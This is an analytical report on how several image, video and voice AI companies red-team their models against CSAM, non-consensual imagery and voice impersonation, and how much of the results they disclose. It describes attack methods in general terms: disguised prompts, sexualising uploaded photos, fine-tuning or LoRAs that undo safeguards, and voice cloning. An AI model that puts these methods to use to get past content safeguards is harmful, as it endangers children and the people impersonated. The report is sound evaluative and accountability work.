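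Stability AI tested all of its models, but how each one behaves on prompts that nobody tried is uncertain. The company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing, for each model, the number of prompts tested, the number of failures and the definition of a failure. The law on CSAM is a weak reason for omitting these figures, since the prompts concern adults.

Stability AI belongs to the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual abuse. The coalition has written a guide called *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, partly to make red-teaming figures easier to interpret.

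### Runway's figures for its filter

Runway describes broader tests than Stability AI but gives no results from them. McDowell writes that the company tests each model before release, across text, image, video and audio, to find ways a user could make sexual content involving minors. It runs these tests "to the extent legally permissible", which leaves open whether Runway uses adult prompts, as Stability AI does, or some other method. McDowell adds that the safeguards have to keep pace as Runway moves towards generating content in real time. A filter has much less time to check a live video stream than a finished clip.

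Runway was more specific in October 2024 about the software that moderates its service. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared Runway's own image and video filter with the best outside product the company had tried, using data new to both systems.

| Measure | Runway's filter | Best outside product |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of violating items that the filter catches | 88% | 79% |
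| False-positive rate: share of harmless items that it flags | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| F1 score: recall and precision combined | 83% | 70% |

The post doesn't give precision, the share of flags that are correct, but readers can calculate it from the F1 score and recall. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. With Runway's F1 score of 0.83 and recall of 0.88, precision is 0.83 × 0.88 / (2 × 0.88 − 0.83), or about 79 percent. The same calculation gives about 63 percent for the outside product.

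Precision also depends on how common violations are in the test data. Runway's figures for its filter, including 79 percent precision and a 2.8 percent false-positive rate, imply that about 10 percent of the test items were violations. The outside product's figures imply about 11 percent. These estimates are close enough to suggest that both systems were given the same test and that Runway calculated the scores consistently.

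A real service probably has a much lower share of violations, since most customers are making adverts or short films. Here is what Runway's filter would do with 100,000 items if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same:

| Share of items that violate the rules | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,800 | 1,200 | 2,520 | 78% |
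| 1% | 880 | 120 | 2,772 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 12 | 2,797 | 3% |

If one item in a thousand breaks the rules, about 97 of every 100 flags are false alarms. This is a general problem with looking for rare events, and Runway's filter would still produce about half as many false alarms as its rival. But with so many false alarms, a company can't sensibly ban a customer for a single flag. Runway's system looks for people who try repeatedly, which helps, although a director working on a horror film might also trigger it repeatedly.

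Ghadiyaram doesn't give the size of the test set or name the outside product. The post gives one score for all "inappropriate content", so the filter could be excellent at recognising gore but poor at recognising a sexualised teenager. It is also unclear whether the test included material from people trying to evade the filter, so the 88 percent recall may not hold against someone who changes the request after every block.

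These figures measure a filter. They don't show how often Runway's models produce prohibited material, and a customer's chance of getting it depends on both. If a model produced the video for half of all prohibited requests and the filter missed 12 percent of those videos, about 6 percent of the requests would succeed. If the model produced it for only 1 percent of requests, about one in 800 would succeed with the same filter. Runway has published no figure for the model, and its figure for the filter is now two years old.

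Ghadiyaram also says that Runway was building safeguards against videos of "known personalities", but gives no figures. These safeguards would help celebrities and politicians more than private individuals, whom a filter would not be designed to recognise.

### Can people recognise a Gen-4.5 video?

Runway has published one study with a full method, *The Turing Reel*, although it concerns deception in general and doesn't test any safeguard. In January 2026 the company asked 1,043 people to judge whether short videos were real or came from its model Gen-4.5. Researchers took real stock clips of faces, moving people, animals, nature and cities, and gave the first frame of each to the model, which generated a continuation. They used the first result every time and cut all the clips to five seconds. Each participant saw ten real and ten generated videos in random order.

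Participants in Runway's test were right 57.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Only 99 of them, or 9.5 percent, judged at least 15 of the 20 videos correctly, which was Runway's threshold for reliable detection. Even those 99 may not have been much more skilled than the rest, because if every participant had the same 57.1 percent chance of judging each video correctly, about 8 percent would reach 15 by luck.

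According to The Information, Runway came up with the study after its own employees had trouble telling the model's videos from real footage. The company used the results partly to show how good the model was, but they are also evidence of risk, because they suggest that most viewers can't spot a fake video by looking carefully.

Participants were best at telling real videos from fake ones when the videos showed faces, hands or human actions, getting 58 to 65 percent right. They did worse than chance on animals and architecture. Impersonation depends on human faces, so the overall figure slightly overstates how well the model would fool people in that case. But participants knew that about half of the videos might be fake, and someone scrolling through social media has no such warning.

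The study didn't test whether Runway's service would block attempts to put a real person into a false or humiliating scene. Runway could run that test with adult volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs, and report the number of attempts and successes in as much detail as it did here.

### ElevenLabs' claim about red teaming

Testing a voice model for impersonation raises few of the legal problems of testing for CSAM, because a safeguard failure doesn't produce an illegal image. Consenting employees can record their own voices and then try to clone each other's, as an impostor would.

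ElevenLabs mentions red teaming on its safety page but doesn't even say what the testers were looking for. They might have tried to clone voices without permission, or checked only whether the model would read out threats and abuse. In a 2026 case study that NIST lists, ElevenLabs refers readers to the same safety page, its use policy and a separate safety framework for voice agents.

ElevenLabs acknowledges on its safety page that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones. In 2024, Runway reported figures for both kinds of error in its visual filter. ElevenLabs could likewise report how many impostors its voice checks let through and how many genuine speakers they turn away.

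## Tests by outside parties the developers chose

Specialists who follow offenders' methods know tricks that a model's developers may never have seen, and an outside firm can put the same prompts to competitors' models. But the developer that hires the firm chooses which models to submit, sees the results before the public does and decides how much to publish.

Black Forest Labs has given the fullest account of an outside test, an evaluation of its FLUX.2 models by the firm Cinder. Stability AI had help from a British police unit, and ElevenLabs works with a government institute on a different kind of question. Runway's published results come from its own work, and it is unclear whether it has hired outside testers.

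### How Cinder tested FLUX.2

Cinder tested five open-weights models before Black Forest Labs released them. The largest was FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other four were klein models with 4 to 9 billion. Black Forest Labs made the klein series by distillation, or training a smaller or faster model to imitate another one. Distillation can change how a model behaves, so Cinder examined saved versions from before, during and after both fine-tuning and distillation.

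The evaluations used about 3,800 prompts in total, some text-only and some with one or more pictures. The text attacks ranged from open requests to disguised ones, including some that asked for several harmless-looking features that together would make a prohibited image. With uploaded pictures, the testers tried to sexualise clothed people, make someone look younger, or combine people and scenes.

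This range is a strength, because a model that refuses blunt requests may still comply with disguised ones. But Black Forest Labs published no separate results for each kind of attack, and a low average violation rate is possible even with a serious weakness. If a tenth of the prompts asked the model to undress someone in a photograph, and it complied with a tenth of those and no others, its overall violation rate would be only 1 percent.

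Human labellers judged whether each picture was NCII or CSAM, using criteria for CSAM that followed legal definitions. They also recorded how a model avoided a prohibited result, such as by cropping the picture, and Black Forest Labs used these notes to improve its fine-tuning. People can disagree about whether a figure looks 17 or 20, but the company doesn't report how many labellers saw each picture or how often they agreed. It also doesn't explain the legal arrangements for generating and reviewing what it calls "potential CSAM".

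Cinder ran the same evaluation on rival open models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. According to Black Forest Labs, its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weights models. Safety training after the main training run had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints, and the klein models had the fewest. Later tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities.

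The drop between checkpoints is good evidence that the safety training had some effect. The size of that effect is unclear because Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether Cinder reused its prompts. The company used Cinder's findings on earlier checkpoints to decide what to fix. If Cinder then tested the final models with the same prompts, or close variations of them, the models may have learned to resist those prompts in particular. Prompts that the training team had never seen would give a fairer estimate of how the models respond to new users.

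### What a 98 percent reduction leaves

Black Forest Labs published a chart of violation rates, but it plotted each model's rate relative to that of the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Readers can see that one model failed a tenth as often as another, but not how often either failed. The company also doesn't give the starting rates for its reductions of 77 and 98 percent.

The following table shows what those reductions would mean for three possible starting rates. The chances assume that attempts are independent.

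| Violation rate of the earlier checkpoint | Rate after a 77% cut | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Rate after a 98% cut | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.7% | 90% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 71% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 21% | 0.2% | 2% |

If a model produced prohibited material for half of prompts, a 77 percent cut would still leave it doing so for about one prompt in nine. Someone could try nine prompts in a few minutes. A 98 percent cut would leave one in a hundred.

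The comparison with rivals narrows the range a little. A rival can fail at most 100 percent of the time, so a model with less than a tenth of a rival's rate must fail less than 10 percent of the time. If this holds for each of the five FLUX.2 models, none of them ended at 11.5 percent, and any whose rate fell by 77 percent started below about 43 percent. But Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether "10 times fewer" applies to each model or only to an average. Even at a rate just under 10 percent, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

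The true rates may be far lower, but they were probably not all zero, since Cinder's later tests found that moderation could remove the remaining vulnerabilities.

Black Forest Labs' description also leaves unclear how thoroughly Cinder tested each model. In November, the company had reported about 2,800 prompts for dev and its rivals. If the February total of 3,800 includes those, about 1,000 prompts were left for the four klein models, or at most 250 each. A model that passed all 250 could still have a violation rate of 1.2 percent. If Cinder put all 3,800 prompts to every model, a perfect score would mean a rate below 0.1 percent.

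This uncertainty matters most for the widely used klein models. Their good result may reflect better safety training, but smaller models may also be worse at following complicated instructions, and a picture that comes out wrong counts as a pass. The labellers' notes on how each model responded could help distinguish safe behaviour from failed attempts, but the company hasn't published them.

Cinder also tested rival models that could both generate and edit pictures on both tasks, but the other rivals on only one. If attacks with uploaded photographs succeed more often than text prompts, a model that accepts only text had an easier test, and the comparison would understate the FLUX.2 models' advantage over it. The comparison would exaggerate that advantage if text attacks succeed more often.

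A table showing the number of prompts and failures for each model, by type of harm and attack, would answer most of these questions. It could omit the prompts themselves, so it would give offenders little help. Black Forest Labs already names the most vulnerable model, which is arguably more useful to offenders than such a table would be.

### How much the client controlled

Ben Brooks, who leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, said the company and Cinder had built the evaluation and benchmark together. He was speaking in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Black Forest Labs. Adam Chen, who heads the Black Forest Labs legal team, credited Brooks with setting the right levels and putting the tests in place.

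Working together makes sense for finding faults, because the developer knows how its model works and what it has already tried, and the testers know how people abuse such models. It is less suited to ranking a company against its competitors, because the client helped design the comparison in which it came out ahead. Black Forest Labs doesn't explain who wrote the prompts or picked the rival models. It asked Cinder to test "leading" open models from other firms, but in the interview Brooks described the tenfold advantage more narrowly, as one over models from big Chinese technology companies.

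Cinder's tests for Black Forest Labs found that moderation tools can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but Cinder has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells such tools. *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) describes it as a "moderation infrastructure company" whose tools the video company Synthesia has adopted. The finding is plausible, since a filter can catch a picture that the model should not have made. But Black Forest Labs gives no figures for it and doesn't identify the moderation tools. Filters also help only where someone runs them, which the klein 4B licence doesn't require.

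Neither company appears to have published Cinder's full report, so the public has only Black Forest Labs' summary. Naming the tester still makes that summary somewhat more credible, because Cinder has a reputation to protect and could object if its work were misrepresented, whereas nobody outside the company can vouch for an anonymous evaluation.

Black Forest Labs had previously used another specialist, ActiveFence. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, ActiveFence's case study for prospective customers, describes several rounds of tests with hundreds of prompts written by experts. Early checkpoints, from before safety training, were susceptible to requests for sexually explicit pictures and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Every round uncovered critical risks, and Black Forest Labs used the findings to retrain its models. Grove Ventures (2025),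 a venture capital firm, described this work in October 2025, a month before the release of FLUX.2 dev.

These findings are a good argument for outside testing, because ActiveFence found failures that other safety checks had missed. They also show that a client can influence the standards, since ActiveFence and Black Forest Labs agreed on the risk thresholds and the boundaries of acceptable content. ActiveFence published no violation rates. Readers can't tell how dangerous an output had to be to count as a failure, or how many failures the final models still had.

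### Safeguards that people can train away

Cinder published results only for the models as Black Forest Labs released them. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. This is a large gap for open-weight models. Brooks conceded in the interview that people with enough data, computing power and expertise can start to undo the built-in protections.

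The company replies that its safeguards make doing so harder, and it expects an attacker to need more skill, data and computing power than with other models. It relies on Hugging Face and CivitAI, another site for sharing models, to remove LoRAs made for abuse. There is some logic to this. A model trained on little pornography has less to relearn, so an attacker may have to supply more of it. Moderation on the popular sites also makes abusive LoRAs harder for casual users to find, though it can't stop people from sharing them privately.

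But Black Forest Labs only expects this and has not published measurements to support it. Its own marketing also suggests the opposite. In October 2026, the company promoted FLUX 3 Image Klein as cheaper to adapt because of its small size, and people with bad intentions would get the same savings.

An outside tester could fine-tune each model on lawful images of consenting adults and record how many pictures and hours of computing it took to bring the violation rate for adult nudity back to that of the early checkpoint. The company's argument would be strong if the FLUX.2 models took a hundred times as much work as their rivals, but the 98 percent reduction would matter much less if an amateur could undo it in an afternoon. This test would not settle the question for CSAM, but it would largely avoid the legal danger.

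### Safer than rivals as a reason for release

Black Forest Labs used the comparison with other models to help decide whether to release its own. It wanted to assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. The model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, which came before FLUX.2, lists higher resilience than similar open models among the findings that led the company to approve that release in 2025. NVIDIA reprints the card.

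The argument is reasonable up to a point. An offender who can already download Hunyuan Image 3.0 gains little from a model that refuses far more often. Withholding the safer model would mainly hurt legitimate users, who might then choose a less safe one.

However, a relative standard sets no upper limit on risk. A model that fails a tenth as often as its rivals fails 3 percent of the time if they fail 30 percent of the time, and 9 percent if they fail 90 percent, yet the standard rates both results equally. The test is therefore easier to pass when other companies are careless. The developer of a new model could also count FLUX as part of the baseline, even if FLUX had raised the risk.

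Failure counts also don't measure how convincing the resulting pictures are. In its own quality tests, Black Forest Labs rated FLUX 3 Image Klein 70 points above FLUX.2 klein 9B at image editing on the Elo scale, a ranking system from chess. By the usual formula, that means people would prefer the newer model's picture about 60 percent of the time. Two models could have the same violation rate even if the better one made more believable fake nudes. If someone removed the safeguards from both, an offender would probably choose the one with better pictures, so that model's marginal risk could be higher after modification than Cinder's comparison suggests.

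Brooks opposes laws that would define an acceptable level of risk. In the a16z interview, he argued that a company with a closed model could meet such a limit fairly easily because it controls the filters, but an open-weights developer would struggle. He was more sympathetic to laws requiring companies to disclose their risk assessments and evaluations. That position would be more persuasive if Black Forest Labs disclosed absolute rates. Governments and customers could then judge the remaining risk without a fixed legal limit.

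The company has since disclosed less. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), a feed that copies company announcements, reproduces the safety section of the October launch post for FLUX 3 Image Klein. Black Forest Labs reported there that its staff had red-teamed the model and that Cinder had found "substantially fewer vulnerabilities" than in other popular open-weights models. In the announcement, the company didn't give the number of prompts or say how many times fewer vulnerabilities Cinder found. It also didn't name the other models in the safety test, although it named those in its quality comparison and gave their sizes.

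Black Forest Labs promised safety tests for FLUX 3 in July. Its December launch post for FLUX 3.1 Image, as copied by Releasebot, doesn't mention any. The company may have had good results that it chose not to publish, but outsiders can't tell whether the new model is safer than FLUX.2. They have even less information about video and speech, for which no Cinder results appear to be public.

### The police test of Stable Diffusion 3

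Stability AI usually tests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) using prompts about adults. For Stable Diffusion 3, it also worked with a British law enforcement unit, the Online CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) Covert Intelligence Team, or OCCIT. Stability AI reports that they carried out red-teaming exercises before release and that "no CSAM was able to be generated".

This appears to be more direct evidence than the adult prompts provide, because it concerns the prohibited material itself. Police officers who investigate these crimes should also know how offenders write their requests, and a police unit is better placed than a company's employees to attempt such a test lawfully.

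But Stability AI describes the exercise in a single sentence. It doesn't say how many prompts the testers used, how long they spent, or whether officers ran the tests themselves or advised the company's staff.

It is also unclear whether they tested the model alone or a hosted version with filters in front of it. A good result from the hosted version could come entirely from the filters. The company also doesn't mention uploaded photographs or attempts to fine-tune the model.

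Stability AI reports a police test of only one model in that period, so the test can't support its broader claim that it found no CSAM-related problems in any of its generative models. That claim still depends on the adult prompts.

OCCIT may have good reasons to keep its methods secret, since a list of failed prompts would save offenders effort. Those reasons don't apply to the number of attempts or the model version.

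### ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced a three-year research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). ElevenLabs gives the institute access to its most advanced voice models for large, controlled studies of how well people can tell an AI agent from a human in a natural conversation. Researchers will also study whether people behave differently, or disclose more information, depending on which they believe they are talking to. The announced work doesn't include testing new models before release.

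UK AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* also mentions shared research on emerging risks, mitigations and best practices. That research could include tests of ElevenLabs' safeguards, but neither side has announced any.

The two sides extended the partnership in June through the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), which adds studies of how an agent's characteristics affect how people perceive it. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and contains no commitment to test models before release.

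The government has interests in the company besides safety. The memorandum covers the use of voice AI in public services, and ElevenLabs announced at the same time that it would double its British workforce this year. A government that wants the company to grow and may buy its products isn't a fully independent examiner. These interests won't necessarily distort an experiment, but they are a reason for the institute to publish its methods and results in full.

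There was no sign of results from the partnership by early December. In June, UK AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems say they are AI when asked, in text or speech. It measures the system's answers, so it can't show how often listeners notice an artificial voice without asking.

The listener studies could still be valuable. In Runway's experiment with short videos, most people did little better than chance at recognising AI footage, but a live conversation gives a listener more time and more clues. If people still can't recognise an AI voice, advice to listen carefully will not protect them from fraud. If they disclose more to a caller they believe is human, the studies could also help estimate how much harm a convincing voice can do.

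Recognising an AI agent is different from recognising an impostor, though. Someone may notice that an unfamiliar customer service agent is artificial and still believe a cloned voice that sounds like their daughter. The studies also start with voices that ElevenLabs supplied, so they can't show whether its consent checks would stop a stranger from cloning a voice without permission.

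## Evidence from hosted services: reports, filters and provenance marks

Once a hosted service opens to customers, the company can see what people ask it to make, which testers could only guess at before release. US companies must report to NCMEC any suspected CSAM they become aware of, and foreign companies can register to do so voluntarily. Stability AI and Runway have each published how many reports they sent.

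### Reports to NCMEC

Stability AI sent 13 reports between April 2024 and April 2025. McDowell puts Runway's total for 2025 at 516, about 40 times as many, although the two periods overlap by only about four months. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports in total, most of them from five companies.

We found no total for reports from ElevenLabs or Black Forest Labs. ElevenLabs says it refers illegal activity to law enforcement, but doesn't say how often. NCMEC also names 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025, more than half of which lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. The list includes xAI and the image-generation company Invoke, but none of the four companies compared here. Runway sent well over 100 reports, so at least half of them must have included enough information to locate the offence. ElevenLabs and Black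 Forest Labs may be missing from the list because at least half of their reports met that standard, or because they sent fewer than 100 reports, if any.

Even a complete set of totals would cover only crimes against children, not fake nudes of adults or voice fraud.

### Why one company reports more than another

The number of reports a company files depends on how many requests its service handles, what share of them are abusive, how much of that abuse it detects, and how many reports it files per case. If Runway handled ten times as many requests as Stability AI, detected twice the share of abuse and filed twice as many reports per case, it would file 40 times as many reports even with customers who were no more likely to attempt abuse.

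The number of reports can depend heavily on how many users services have, and it also depends on reporting practices. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports to NCMEC grew steadily over a decade, largely because social media companies gained more accounts. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, AI-related reports rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, partly because more AI companies started reporting and reporting practices broadened.

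Companies also differ in what they report. According to figures Thorn published in January 2025, the model-sharing site CivitAI had detected more than 252,000 prohibited prompts and filed 178 reports, all for confirmed AI-generated CSAM. Invoke had detected 2,822 such prompts and reported every one. It therefore filed almost 16 times as many reports as CivitAI, despite detecting about a ninetieth as many prompts.

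Runway's rule for what it reports is unclear. Ghadiyaram wrote in 2024 that the company reported both CSAM and attempts to generate it, while McDowell mentions only confirmed CSAM. If Runway still reports attempts, some of the 516 reports may concern requests that never produced a video.

A report can also mean that a safeguard worked. Stability AI rejects any uploaded image that matches known CSAM, and one user who tries several times can account for several of its 13 reports. The total covers only the hosted service, so a company whose models people mostly download could have a serious problem despite a low count.

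Counts of reports marked as related to generative AI can greatly overstate the amount of AI-made abuse imagery. NCMEC received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and news coverage described a flood of this imagery. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-generated material, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had scanned its training data for known CSAM, with a matching threshold so loose that many of the matches were false. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for anything from a generated picture to a text request or a file in a dataset. NCMEC has since separated out Amazon's reports, which passed 1.1 million for the full year. It counted more than 182,000 others in which offenders had, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM.

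Comparing Runway with Stability AI would require each company's number of active users, the number of uploads and requests it scanned, and the number of accounts behind its reports. It would also require separate counts for uploads of existing abuse images and attempts to generate new ones. Runway advertises 60 million users, which would put its 516 reports at about nine per million users, but 60 million isn't the number of people who used the service in 2025.

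None of these figures would show how much abuse the filters miss. To estimate this, a company could have moderators check a random sample of content that the filters passed. Stability AI's moderators already review some unflagged content, so the company could publish how often they find a violation.

### What a useful transparency report contains

The Tech Coalition's 2026 guide recommends that every company publish how much abusive content it found and acted on, how many accounts it acted on, and how many reports it sent to authorities. It encourages AI developers to add what they found in training data and to separate red-teaming results from customers' behaviour. They can also report how many prompts they blocked. Companies should explain how they compiled each figure.

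The following table checks the four companies' main safety documents against that list:

| Figure | Stability AI | Runway | ElevenLabs | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive content acted on | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Accounts acted on | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Reports to authorities | 13 | 516 | None found | None found |
| CSAM in training data | "0%", after scanning a subset | None found | None found | None found |
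| Red-teaming results | Share of models with problems | None found | None found | Rates relative to other models |
| Blocked prompts | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Stability AI does best of the four, and the Tech Coalition lists its child safety page as an example for others. It is also the only one to explain that one user can generate several reports. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* states that the company also issues reports under that law, with moderation data and its average monthly users in the EU. Those reports could provide user numbers, which Stability AI and Runway leave out, though only for the EU.

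The guide calls for totals but not the number of users or requests, so a company could follow it fully and readers still couldn't calculate a rate.

Thorn's first annual progress report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), relies on information that companies chose to provide. It states that Thorn did not audit any of this information. Companies could answer a survey or link to a report they had already published. Stability AI sent a link, and the sections on training data, stress testing and provenance have no entry for it.

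Companies that agreed to a fuller review received a list of unfinished work. The public knows from this review that Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not yet made red teaming a regular part of development. Anthropic's entry shows that a little detail can make a count clearer. The company detected 859 instances of CSAM in what users submitted and sent 859 reports, so readers know where the material came from and that each instance led to one report.

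### Runway's public-figure setting

In 2024, Runway promised to stop users from generating "known personalities". Keeping that promise now depends partly on its business customers. *Content Moderation System*, Runway's guide for developers who use its API, explains how they can make the filter less strict about recognisable public figures.

The setting can be "auto", the default, or "low", which relaxes the filter, according to the specification published by Cloudflare, an internet company that resells access to Runway's models. There is no option stricter than the default. The setting affects only the filter, so the model can draw the same things under either option. Neither company says how much less strict "low" is. It might allow a politician giving a speech but still block the same politician in a humiliating scene, or it might allow both.

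This choice is reasonable to offer because an advertiser may have an athlete's permission, and a filter may mistake an invented president for a real one. The example in Cloudflare's *RunwayML Gen-4.5* uses "low" for a prompt that describes a press conference with several unnamed speakers.

Runway charges as much for a blocked request as for a successful one and suspends accounts with too many blocked requests. A business therefore has two reasons to choose the "low" setting even if it has no interest in public figures. If it builds an app on Runway's model, its choice could apply to thousands of people who have never seen the setting. The guide doesn't mention any need to prove consent.

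Runway's *Usage Policy* still bans impersonation and the use of another person's image, video or voice without permission. The company has been stricter with its interactive avatars, and at launch it did not allow avatars of public figures without authorisation (*Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*). It could require similar authorisation from API customers before they relax the filter. It could also run the same prompts at both filter settings, using public figures who consent, and publish how many each setting blocked.

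### How well provenance marks work

Stability AI, Black Forest Labs, Runway and ElevenLabs all use C2PA, a standard that attaches to a file a signed record of where the file came from. Stability AI includes the model's name and version and seals the record with a cryptographic certificate so that others can detect changes to the record.

Anyone can remove the record, and Portnoff and Simpson point out that the designers of C2PA did not build it to withstand deliberate misuse. A picture without a record could be a real photograph or an AI image stripped of its metadata. Ghadiyaram described Runway's C2PA marks as "invisible watermarks", but a watermark is part of the picture or sound itself and can remain after the metadata is removed.

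Stability AI adds C2PA provenance metadata only to output from its API. It acknowledges that the other watermarks it tried made images look worse, and that its openly released models don't mark what they generate. The company also has no filters on those models and can't see who uses them. Even a reliable mark wouldn't let police dismiss an abuse image, because the image could be an altered photograph of a real child.

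ElevenLabs has published more about detection than the other three companies. Its speech classifier estimates whether a clip came from its models. At launch, ElevenLabs claimed more than 99 percent accuracy on unmodified audio. Accuracy was above 90 percent after compression or added echo, and fell further with more editing.

ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* now reports 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall on unmodified files. In a test of 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 1,000 clips from other sources, the tool would miss 200 of the ElevenLabs clips and wrongly flag about eight of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 90 percent. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. The company doesn't explain why these figures differ from its launch claim. It may have used a different mix of clips, or the classifier may have become less accurate as the voices improved.

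In August 2025, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* carried a warning that the tool did not reliably recognise speech from the company's own Eleven v3 model. ElevenLabs now says the tool works only with older speech models.

The replacement is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that hides an inaudible pattern in the sound. ElevenLabs adopted it in June 2026 (Sood, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, 2026). Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the pattern survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. Fletcher also reports a high detection rate and few false positives in the company's own tests, but gives no figures for either.

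ElevenLabs started by watermarking text-to-speech for free users and some paid features. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a plan to cover every subscription and audio product during July, and says that nothing generated before June 2026 has the watermark. The classifier can't reliably identify Eleven v3 speech from before then either, so a fraudster's old recordings made with that model could pass both checks.

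People also have to know which detector to use. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, Google's SynthID tools could not yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks. A user has to sign in to ElevenLabs and upload the file. This can help a bank or a journalist investigate a recording, but it won't help a parent during a phone call.

### Who is responsible for other companies' models

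Runway and ElevenLabs now sell access to models they did not develop. *Runway API v1* (2024), an unofficial developer guide updated in May 2026, lists 18 video models available through Runway, including Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and several versions of Kling. Runway's safety page describes how the company filters training data and red-teams "our models", below a banner advertising unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, another outside model.

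Runway can't filter the training data of a model that another company has already trained. It could apply its account bans and its checks on uploads and finished videos to every model on the site, but its safety page doesn't mention outside models, so customers can't tell whether it does. The original developer may have tested the model, perhaps with its own filters, but that test wouldn't show how the model behaves with Runway's filters. Only Runway can test the model and those filters together as customers use them.

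ElevenLabs warns that audio from third-party models on its platform generally has no watermark. Its detector can therefore give different results for two clips made through the same account, depending on which model the customer picked.

Thorn's progress report has a similar gap concerning Black Forest Labs. Mistral AI, a French developer that signed the Safety by Design principles, told Thorn that it had no image generator of its own and relied on Black Forest Labs. Portnoff and Simpson saw no shortfall in Mistral's stress testing, although it described child safety evaluations only for its own models and not for the Black Forest Labs model. They faulted Mistral only for not checking whether the C2PA marks on images from that model could withstand misuse.

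## Independent tests of voice-cloning safeguards

ElevenLabs publishes no results from its own red teaming, so the best public evidence on whether its safeguards stop impersonation comes from journalists and campaign groups. Testing the safeguards takes little more than an account and a recording of somebody's voice. The results are mixed. In 2024, ElevenLabs blocked some well-known politicians' voices while its competitors blocked none, but a year later a tester could clone a colleague's voice by ticking a box and paying $5.

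### Safeguards added after public abuse

ElevenLabs released a beta version of its voice generator on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Within about a week, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were sharing clips of fake celebrity voices. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Reporters at The Verge tried the tool and generated a clip of an imitation of President Biden's voice announcing an invasion of Russia.

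ElevenLabs reacted quickly. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (1 February 2023) lists three planned measures: stopping free users from creating custom voices, releasing a tool to detect ElevenLabs audio, and banning accounts that people reported for harmful content. The company was also considering full identity checks and manual approval of every cloning request. Manual approval, the strictest option, is not among the steps in the company's current guide to instant cloning.

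These measures did not prevent a more serious case in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Biden voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's classifier gave the audio an 84 percent match, but only after the security firm Pindrop had cleaned up the recording. ElevenLabs had about 40 staff at the time, five of whom handled content. The political consultant who admitted organising the calls received a $6 million fine, according to NBC Miami.

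In February 2024, ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", a list of people whose voices customers can't clone. It began with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, Nover reported that spring in *Hello?*. By the US election in November, the list covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024).

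The Verge showed in January 2023 that ElevenLabs' tool could imitate Biden, but the company announced a block on his voice only after somebody had used a clone of it to mislead voters.

### What happens when a customer clones a voice

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of voice cloning. Instant cloning uses a short recording as a reference while the model generates speech, and doesn't change the model. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one to two minutes of clear audio and sets a minimum of ten seconds. Professional cloning fine-tunes the model on 30 minutes to three hours of recordings. The fine-tuning usually takes three to six hours, and the result copies the speaker's habits and emotional range more closely. An impostor will usually prefer instant cloning, because ten seconds of a stranger's speech is much easier to find on social media than half an hour of clean audio.

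ElevenLabs requires anyone who wants to clone a voice to provide contact and payment details at sign-up, which it uses to turn away accounts linked to fraud or to high-risk places. The company also says it can trace every clip to the account that made it. Payment details and tracing may deter customers who would be easy to identify, and they help investigators afterwards. But they don't establish whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, and a stolen card could lead investigators to the wrong person.

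When a customer uploads a recording, software compares it with ElevenLabs' no-go list. According to the company's *What are No-Go Voices?*, nobody can use a blocked clone. The list protects only people ElevenLabs has thought to add, so it can't protect someone like a pensioner's grandson, whose voice the company has no reason to include.

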